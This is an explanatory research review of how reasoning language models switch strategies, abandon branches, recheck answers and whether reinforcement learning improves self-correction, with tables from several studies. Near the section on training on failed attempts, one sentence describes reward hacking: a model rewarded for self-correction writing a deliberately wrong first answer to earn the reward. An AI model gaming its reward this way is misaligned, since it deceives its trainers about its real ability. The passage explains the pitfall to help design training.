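In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to switch thoughts less. They look for switches using either a list of marker words or entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next token, which must be high on both sides of a paragraph break. The entropy test can find switches that contain no marker word. In one trace, a model moved from reasoning about angles to using coordinates and wrote only "Let me think about the coordinates".

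For each thought, the program gives the model only the question and that thought, and suppresses switch words until the model reaches an answer. If the answer is right, the thought counts as promising. Peng, Yang and colleagues then fine-tune the model to prefer this direct continuation over what it originally wrote after the thought.

The training problems were all olympiad-level mathematics. The table shows the average change over three mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, then the change on coding alone.

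| Model | Tokens saved (%) | Accuracy gain (points) | Tokens saved, coding (%) | Accuracy gain, coding (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.0 | 1.85 | 23.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.5 | 4.00 | 20.8 | 11.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19.3 | 2.30 | 21.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.4 | 2.93 | 15.9 | 3.3 |

If the averages weight the four benchmarks equally, the gain on the three mathematics benchmarks was between 1.5 and 2.8 points. The transfer to coding suggests that the models learned a general tendency to stay with an approach, and it is good evidence that many of their original switches weren't helping.

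It is weaker evidence that those switches were premature. A model that usually solves a problem will also usually solve it when given the question and almost any thought, so many thoughts will pass the test without being useful. In Du and colleagues' terms, the test measures the value after a thought, but the relevant quantity is how much the thought increases that value. The method as described also doesn't require the original trace to have ended in a wrong answer, so some training pairs may teach the model to stop once it has done enough. That would save tokens but has little to do with giving up too soon.

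### Branches that could still have worked

In all these studies, a language model judges whether an abandoned line was promising. Li and colleagues could compute this for their puzzles, using a program that checks whether a correct solution is still reachable from any point in the trace. They found that about half the switches with a marker word abandoned a branch that could no longer succeed (58% on ZebraLogic, 47% on the 24 Game and 51% on PlanBench). Penalizing those words would therefore keep the model in a branch that can't succeed about as often as in one that still can.

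Most real cases also lack marker words, which appeared at only a quarter of the events Li and colleagues counted as abandonment. They count it as branch abandonment when the model leaves a hypothesis that could still lead to a correct solution, and as subgoal abandonment when it drops an achievable subgoal and never completes it.

In a 24 Game with the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12, Qwen3-8B considered 12 × 2 and set out to get 2 from 1 and 7. It tried 7 − 1, considered dividing 7 by something, and moved on to 12 − 8. The program flagged this as branch abandonment, because 8 − 7 + 1 = 2 and so 12 × 2 would have worked. But the model's mistake was leaving the 8 out of its subgoal. It was right to drop the subgoal it had written, because 1 and 7 can't make 2 by themselves.

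Models can also return to a subgoal that they were right to drop. In a game with the numbers 8, 8, 8 and 11, Qwen3-8B set the subgoal of making 3 from 8, 8 and 11 so that it could multiply the result by the remaining 8. No combination that uses all three numbers gives 3. The model dropped the subgoal but returned to it 64 steps later as "another idea".

Four researchers who work on language models reviewed a sample of the flagged abandonments and confirmed 14 of 44 (32%), compared with 27% for steps flagged by switch words. The true rate is probably higher than 32%, because people reading a trace can easily miss that 8 − 7 + 1 solves the puzzle. For 11 flags from the two methods, the reviewers couldn't tell from the text whether the branch was still viable. When Li and colleagues showed them the program's calculation, they settled nine of these and agreed with the program on seven. Even so,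 the counts below include many events that a reader wouldn't call giving up too soon.

### What a dropped subgoal costs

Qwen3-8B abandoned at least one branch in 47% of its traces. On the two tasks where the program tracks subgoals, it abandoned at least one subgoal in 16% of traces. The median gap between leaving a branch and returning to it was 20.8% of the trace's tokens, and the median gap for subgoals was 46.7%.

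If the model never returns to a subgoal, this measure counts everything up to the end of the trace. The model never resumed 94% of its dropped subgoals, so the 46.7% figure mostly shows that a typical drop happens about halfway through. As with wrongly rejected branches, the model may be making progress elsewhere. Li and colleagues also caution that the drop didn't necessarily cause the text that followed.

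Abandoning a branch or subgoal had a small effect on answers. Li and colleagues compared traces of the same length on the same task using odds ratios, which show how many times higher the odds of a wrong answer are when an event occurs. The ratio was 1.07 for abandoned branches (95% interval 0.95 to 1.20) and 1.24 for abandoned subgoals (1.03 to 1.46). If 20% of traces without an abandoned subgoal ended in a wrong answer, a ratio of 1.24 would mean that about 24% of traces with one did too. The ratio was 2.90 for infeasible derivations, which are steps that contradict the model's own results. With the same 20% baseline, that would mean about 42% of traces with one ended in a wrong answer.

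Comparing different attempts at the same problem gave ratios of 0.83 for branches and 1.18 for subgoals, neither clearly different from 1. The average for branches combines tasks with opposite results. Leaving a viable branch was associated with more wrong answers on PlanBench and fewer on the 24 Game, where the model returned to the branch 71% of the time.

Matching traces by length could hide some of the harm of dropping a branch, because dropping one may make a trace longer, and longer traces may fail more often. Still, traces with an abandoned branch were less likely to run out of tokens than others of the same length.

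In more than 80% of cases on ZebraLogic and the 24 Game, the model abandoned a branch without marking it as closed. On the 24 Game, it typically dropped an idea just after proposing it, before trying or evaluating it. This looks more like one idea replacing another than a search that compares options.

Qwen3-8B also often stays too long in branches that can no longer succeed. Li and colleagues compared attempts at the same question in which one trace finished and another ran out of tokens. On ZebraLogic, the traces that ran out spent a median of 5,065 tokens in such branches, compared with 2,588 for those that finished. On PlanBench, the figures were 10,860 and 4,724. Making the model always persist longer would make this problem worse.

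### Leaving a finished solution

Sometimes the model abandons a complete, correct answer. Li and colleagues looked at traces that ended in a wrong answer or ran out of tokens. The model had written a correct solution at some point in 17% of these traces on ZebraLogic, 31% on the 24 Game and 15% on PlanBench.

In a 24 Game puzzle with 4, 6, 10 and 11, Qwen3-8B found the correct solution (4 × 6) × (11 − 10) and confirmed that it was valid. It then wrote "Suppose I try other combinations" and started on 11 + 10. Among 24 Game traces that contained a correct solution but still failed, 54% ended with a wrong answer and 34% ran out of tokens.

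The reviewers confirmed 77% of the flags for this kind of switch, so the evidence is stronger than for abandoned branches. However, most traces in which the model continued after a correct solution still ended with the right answer.

### Do changes of strategy help?

If models often switch strategies too soon, traces with a switch should end in a correct answer less often than traces without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, tested this on more than a million traces. They used outcome-based reinforcement learning to train two Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion. All three worked on mathematics, and the smallest also worked on cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles around a grid to free one car.

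A trace counted as containing a shift only if it included a phrase such as "wait" and GPT-4o judged that the model had then materially changed its reasoning. Shifts occurred in 6.31% of traces. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift, compared with 16.44% of those without.

The table divides those results by task.

| Task | Traces with a shift (%) | Accuracy with a shift (%) | Accuracy without a shift (%) |
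|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptic crosswords | 1.2 | 20.1 | 9.6 |
| MATH-500 | 2.6 | 14.4 | 32.7 |
| Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The model almost never solved a Rush Hour puzzle, with or without a shift. These puzzles supplied about 83% of the traces with a shift but 41% of the others, which makes shifts look worse in the combined comparison. Excluding Rush Hour, accuracy is about 15% for traces with a shift and 28% for the others, so the ratio falls from more than six to less than two. The gap in percentage points hardly changes, because removing Rush Hour raises both figures by similar amounts.

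The remaining gap comes from mathematics, and problem difficulty explains much of it. The raw difference on MATH-500 was 18.4 points, but it fell to 8.3 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem. On crosswords, traces with a shift did better, but the advantage was not statistically significant after the same adjustment.

Even the 8.3-point difference may not be an effect of shifting. A model may change approach for a good reason, such as reaching a contradiction, when its attempt is already going wrong. To measure the effect of the shift itself, researchers would have to resample from just before it and compare continuations that switch with continuations that don't.

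The traces were also short. The mathematics prompt set a hard limit of 750 output tokens, so a model that changes approach halfway may not have room to finish. DeepSeek-R1, tested with matching prompts, got only about 54% of MATH-500 right, although Wang, Liu and colleagues measured 92.5% on the benchmark's hardest level. These results are therefore weak evidence about traces that run to thousands of tokens.

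### A forced second pass

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also had the models reconsider every answer, including those that were already right. They generated an ordinary answer, then ran the model again with the same settings and the added text "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." On MATH-500, the smallest model's accuracy rose by 8.41 points. On crosswords it rose by 0.45, and on Rush Hour by 0.01. The method resembles budget forcing, which also extends the reasoning with "Wait".

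The paper reports how many answers changed in each direction, which is enough to work out the repair and damage rates on MATH-500.

| Model | First pass right (%) | Second pass right (%) | Wrong answers repaired (%) | Right answers spoiled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 40.6 | 23 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 61.1 | 34 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 44.2 | 40.0 | 22 | 37 |

The smallest model changed right answers to wrong ones at the same rate as it corrected wrong ones. Its accuracy rose only because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that was right 90% of the time would lose about 18 points. Llama corrected wrong answers at almost the same rate but changed many more right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell by 4.19 points.

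d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tried three other wordings on the smallest model. With all three, the second pass was more likely to be right when the model had been more uncertain on the first, so the exact words seem to matter little. But every version told the model to reconsider, so the comparison can't separate that instruction from the effect of a second attempt, which also comes with its own allowance of tokens. A control would give the model the same second pass and the same allowance after a neutral sentence, much as Kou and colleagues compared "Wait," with "Next,".

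## Does reinforcement learning make checks work or only more frequent?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made an influential early claim that reinforcement learning teaches models to check their work. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek-R1, from a base model that had only learned to predict text, skipping the usual stage in which a model imitates written solutions. The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model put its reasoning between the required tags. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew much longer.

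Reflective words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common during training, and "wait" rose suddenly after about step 8,000. DeepSeek calls this an "aha moment". In its example, an intermediate version of the model was solving √(a − √(a + x)) = x. It squared both sides, rearranged, and then wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It went back to the original equation and squared both sides again. The printed passage ends before any result changes, so it doesn't show the model correcting an error.

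The word counts are also hard to interpret because they are totals, not adjusted for length, and a longer trace contains more of every word. At step 8,200, DeepSeek raised the maximum output from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both trace length and accuracy jumped. The rise in "wait" came at about the same time, so longer traces may explain part of it.

### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning introduces the word "wait". They examined 18 runs of outcome-based reinforcement learning that started from Qwen and Mistral base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The base models hardly used the word. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but "wait" stayed below 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens in 17 of the runs. In the runs that Kou and colleagues trained themselves, no other reflective opener, such as "hmm" or "let me check", took its place.

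The exception was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which ended at 0.29 uses per 1,000 tokens. Kou and colleagues suspect that its base model had already been trained on reasoning traces.

In most of the models studied, the word "wait" came from training data. OLMo-3 wrote it at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining, but 4.03 times after mid-training, a later stage on selected data that included reasoning traces. Fourteen models started from base models that lacked the word, and 13 of them came to use it after fine-tuning on reasoning traces.

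The table shows what reinforcement learning did to the word from different starting points.

| Starting model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base | 0 → under 0.01 | 10.8 → 91.4 |
| OLMo-3 7B base | 5.07 → 12.68 | 52.3 → 84.9 |
| MiMo-7B base | 4.95 → 6.62 | 65.8 → 76.4 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B, already fine-tuned on traces | 4.52 → 4.23 | 91.4 → 93.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, fine-tuned to write "Wait," | 7.52 → 0 | 41.0 → 77.6 |

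Accuracy rose in every row, whatever happened to the word. (The 32-billion-parameter base model's low starting score comes partly from a prompt format that it handled badly.)

The training recipe also affects how often the model writes "wait". Kou and colleagues trained the OLMo-3 base model with their own recipe, which left out a common penalty for drifting from the starting model. After 400 steps, the rate of "wait" was 0.81 times the base model's, compared with 1.58 times under the developers' recipe at the same step.

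As an example of the increase in OLMo-3, the base model, a middle checkpoint and the final model all solved one problem in traces of 2,000 to 2,800 tokens, but wrote "wait" 10, 16 and 36 times respectively. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1." In the planted-error test, the markers tracked errors more closely after this training, so the extra ones weren't pure noise.

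The last row of the table comes from an experiment by Kou and colleagues. They taught the model to write "Wait" by fine-tuning it on 512 correct traces whose sentences opened with the word, then ran reinforcement learning for 400 steps. After that, the model didn't write the word once in about 3.1 million tokens, and its average response shrank from 2,466 to 767 tokens.

Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's responses had hit the length limit and earned no reward, so training might have favoured shorter responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the word still almost disappeared, even from responses that finished. However, 23% of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the new limit too, so longer responses still risked earning no reward.

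In a version of the first experiment with "Next," as the opener, reinforcement learning removed 88% of those openers as well. In both versions, the researchers could swap the opener for another word without changing the reasoning. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning can remove a verbal habit, but little evidence of what the training does to real checks.

### Checking without the word

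These findings trace the origin of the word "wait", but a model can check its work without using that word. Reinforcement learning taught Lee, Sun and colleagues' CountDown model to mark failed attempts with phrases such as "(not 28)", and switching off a few attention heads disabled the comparison behind those phrases. Counting "wait" would have missed this check, so the 17 runs without the word could contain a lot of checking or very little.

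Checking can also appear before reinforcement learning. In Sea AI Lab's 2025 pilot study, *There May not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues searched the output of base models for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". They found such phrases in every model family they tried except Llama 3. They didn't count "wait" because it doesn't necessarily signal reflection.

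In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), Essential AI tested whether partly trained models could recover from errors. It gave 40 checkpoints of the OLMo-2 models faulty reasoning followed by "Wait,". The reasoning contained either errors that another model had planted or the checkpoint's own failed attempt. Across six tasks, the checkpoints recovered at least once from the other model's faulty reasoning in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and task, and from their own in 154.

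Requiring only one recovery sets a low standard. Accuracy on these tests also rose with the amount of pretraining (an average correlation of 0.76 with the logarithm of computing power), but Essential AI counts every right answer as a form of reflection, even when the model never mentions a mistake. A model that got better at the task and solved the problem afresh would score higher too. The study shows that some recovery from errors exists before any reinforcement learning, so finding it afterwards doesn't prove that reinforcement learning created it.

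### Better first answers

If reinforcement learning made checks work better, models should correct more of their wrong answers after training. Kang and colleagues compared two open models before and after reinforcement learning, and measured how much of the change in accuracy came from first answers and how much came from later text.

| Model | Change from first answers (points) | Change from later text (points) |
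|---|---|---|
| MiroMind-M1 7B | +7.7 | +0.1 |
| MiroMind-M1 32B | +4.6 | +0.3 |

They conclude that the training mainly improves first attempts, not the quality of later reflection. The claim about first attempts is well supported, because first answers accounted for 94% or more of each gain. But this doesn't quite show that reflection failed to improve, because better first answers leave fewer errors for reflection to repair.

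Training could have raised the share of wrong answers the smaller model repaired even if the gain from later text hardly changed. Suppose the model's first answers were right 70% of the time before training and 77.7% after, and later text added 2.0 points before and 2.1 after. If checking never spoiled a right answer, then per 100 questions the model repaired 2.0 of 30 wrong answers before training (6.7%) and 2.1 of 22.3 after (9.4%), so the repair rate rose by about 40%. The 70% and 2.0 are made up, and the real repair rate could have moved either way.

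The first column could also include the effect of better checks, because models check intermediate steps before they reach a complete answer, and catching a slip there makes the first answer right.

Kang and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, to test what models learn from long traces full of reflections. The experiment involved no reinforcement learning. They collected correct traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B in which the right answer appeared more than six times. They cut each trace after its first, second or later candidate answer, up to the sixth, and had the original model finish from there.

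This gave six training sets of 28 million tokens each. The set with one candidate answer per trace covered 6,754 questions, and the set with six covered 3,405. Kang and colleagues trained Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these sets and tested the resulting models on five mathematics benchmarks.

When the traces came from Qwen3-8B, models trained on six candidate answers were on average 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later correction for 0.3. The models trained on six answers also wrote about 5,600 more tokens after their first answer.

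The models learned to write more reflections and became more accurate, but the reflections they wrote while answering caused almost none of the improvement. Kang and colleagues suggest that the models improved because the later parts of the training traces showed them several ways to solve the same problem. Better checking of intermediate steps is a less likely explanation, since the models used about the same number of tokens to reach their first answer whichever training set they had learned from.

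The models had few corrections to imitate in this experiment, however, because even the traces cut at the first candidate answer had to be correct, so most of what followed that answer was confirmation. Kang and colleagues therefore made five more training sets from about 6,000 problems, in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the problems had a trace containing a correction. The chance that a wrong answer led to a right one showed no trend as that share increased. For Llama it was 5.0% with no corrective traces and 5.3% with only corrective traces, and for Qwen it was 4.1% and 3.6%.

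One reason may be that a model trained by imitation learns to copy the whole trace, including the wrong answer before the correction. Each correction is also a small part of a trace thousands of tokens long.

### Training on failed attempts

Researchers can also train models directly to recover from failures. *Search, Fail, Recover* (Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on examples built from its own failures. The model works one step at a time and can continue, finish, or return to an earlier step. A program checks each step against the rules of the task. When a branch fails, the program creates an example that teaches the model to return to the step where the branch began. This is again supervised fine-tuning, so the model gets no reward for correcting itself.

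The clearest test used a maze-like graph in which the model has to reach a goal without entering a forbidden node. The model sees only the moves available from its current position, and a legal move can lead to a dead end several steps later. The table compares models trained only on correct solutions with models that also learned from failed branches.

| Task | Model | Correct solutions only (% solved) | With failed branches (% solved) |
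|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden graph | Qwen3-0.6B | 3.8 | 76.5 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, mixed difficulty | Qwen3-4B | 65 | 82 |
| 4×4 Sudoku, hardest level | Qwen3-4B | 48 | 66 |
| Blocksworld (moving stacked blocks) | Qwen3-4B | 29.4 | 50.4 |

On the graph, error repair clearly improved. The model went back 2.1 times per attempt, up from 0.5, and 47.7% of its returns were to exactly the right place, up from 23.2%. Longer attempts can't explain the improvement, because the average attempt fell from 24.2 steps to 11.0.

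The task is unusually favourable, though, because the environment reveals each dead end and the model doesn't have to detect errors by reasoning alone. A model trained only on correct paths has also had no practice with dead ends.

In Blocksworld, the link between repair and success was much weaker. Going back helped in a little over 11% of the nearly 700 tasks that only the model trained on failed branches solved. Most of the extra successes therefore came from better forward moves, similar to what Kang and colleagues found. On Sudoku, training for longer on failed branches made the model go back more accurately but usually lowered the share of puzzles it solved.

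Beresnev and colleagues cite earlier attempts to train models to correct themselves. *Stream of Search* (2024) trained models on written-out searches, and two 2024 projects, SCoRe and RISE, used reinforcement learning to teach self-correction. A model rewarded for changing a wrong answer into a right one can earn the reward by writing a wrong answer first on purpose. A right first answer therefore has to earn at least as much reward as a corrected one.

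Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, study a different kind of correction. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, on GSM8K solutions with deliberately inserted errors, such as a wrong operator or a missing step. Then they applied reinforcement learning that rewarded only the final answer. They counted a question as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

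Fine-tuning alone gave 13.8% accuracy when all the examples were corrupted and 43.6% when they were clean. After reinforcement learning, both kinds of model reached about 60%. Starting from just eight nonsense examples, such as "655 + 115 = 26", reinforcement learning reached 69.3%, compared with 60.9% from eight examples with correct sums and 35.0% with no examples. Training on wrong sums is unlikely to work better than training on correct ones, so results probably vary by several points from run to run.

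In this study, reinforcement learning corrected what the model had learned from bad examples. The study doesn't measure whether the model corrects mistakes within a trace, but it shows how strongly a reward on the final answer can discourage steps that make the answer wrong. Idle checks are different because they don't affect the answer.

### Why idle checks survive training

The method that DeepSeek used, called GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each question and compares their rewards. Each solution receives a score called its advantage:

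A = (reward − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group)

Training makes every token in a solution more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The tokens of a useless check get the same score as those of the step that solved the problem.

Suppose a model samples 16 solutions, of which 12 are right (reward 1) and four are wrong (reward 0). Each right solution has an advantage of about +0.58, and each wrong one about −1.73. An idle check should be equally common in both groups, appearing in, say, nine of the right solutions and three of the wrong ones. The nine positive advantages add up to about 5.2 and the three negative ones to about −5.2, so they cancel, and training neither strengthens nor weakens the check.

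A check that repairs errors turns some wrong solutions into right ones, so it will be more common among the right ones. If it appears in 11 right solutions and one wrong one, the total is about +4.6, so training strengthens it. Training therefore strengthens checks that work, but it doesn't remove checks that do nothing.

Chance can even strengthen an idle check for a while. If the check appears in ten right solutions and two wrong ones, the total is about +2.3. Kou and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's "superstitious" pigeons, which repeated whatever they happened to be doing when food arrived. They predicted that larger groups of samples would leave fewer idle checks, but didn't test this.

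Training that rewards useful checks can also make unnecessary ones more frequent. If a recheck after "wait" sometimes catches an error, the successful solutions contain many rechecks, including ones made when nothing was wrong. According to Kou and colleagues, training then strengthens the link from "wait" to the recheck, but not the link from an error to "wait".

On an easy question, all 16 solutions may be right. Every reward then equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This could help explain why models recheck so much on easy problems.

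Length changes this only if it reduces reward. A limit on output does so when a trace reaches it, since an unfinished solution usually gets no reward. If few traces reach the limit, it puts almost no pressure on short checks.

Some training even favours long solutions. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning in *Ring-Zero*. In the first stage, they added up the updates from all tokens in a solution, so a correct solution with 10,000 tokens affected the model about ten times as much as a correct one with 1,000 tokens and the same advantage. They list self-verification among the behaviours that appeared without any examples, which shows that the model writes checks but not how many errors the checks repair.

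Tang and colleagues chose this method because base models write short answers, but it made the traces very long, with redundant steps and circular reasoning. To shorten them, they sampled several solutions to each question, kept the shortest correct one, and had the model delete any parts it judged redundant. They then retrained the base model on the results. In the next stage of reinforcement learning, they divided each solution's update by the solution's length.

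Dividing by length removes the advantage that long solutions had, but it doesn't penalize checks that do nothing. Keeping only the shortest correct solution does penalize them, but it also penalizes useful checks that had no error to catch that time, because both kinds only add text to a solution that was already correct.

A small cost per token would treat the two differently, provided the reward also counts the errors that checks prevent. In terms of the earlier repair formula, a check is worth writing when

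(1 − a)r − a·h > c

where a is the chance that the answer is already right, r and h are the repair and damage rates, and c is the cost of the check's tokens. Suppose c is 0.01 and checks never do damage. On a hard problem with a = 50% and r = 10%, the check gains 0.05 and is worth writing. On an easy problem with a = 98% and r = 30%, it gains only 0.006 and isn't. If c is zero, it pays to write both, and a check that never repairs anything is free.

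A penalty like this would push models to check more on hard problems and less on easy ones, the reverse of what Kang and colleagues found in most of their models. A model could learn this only if its activations carry information, as it writes, about which of its answers are doubtful. The probe results suggest that they carry some.
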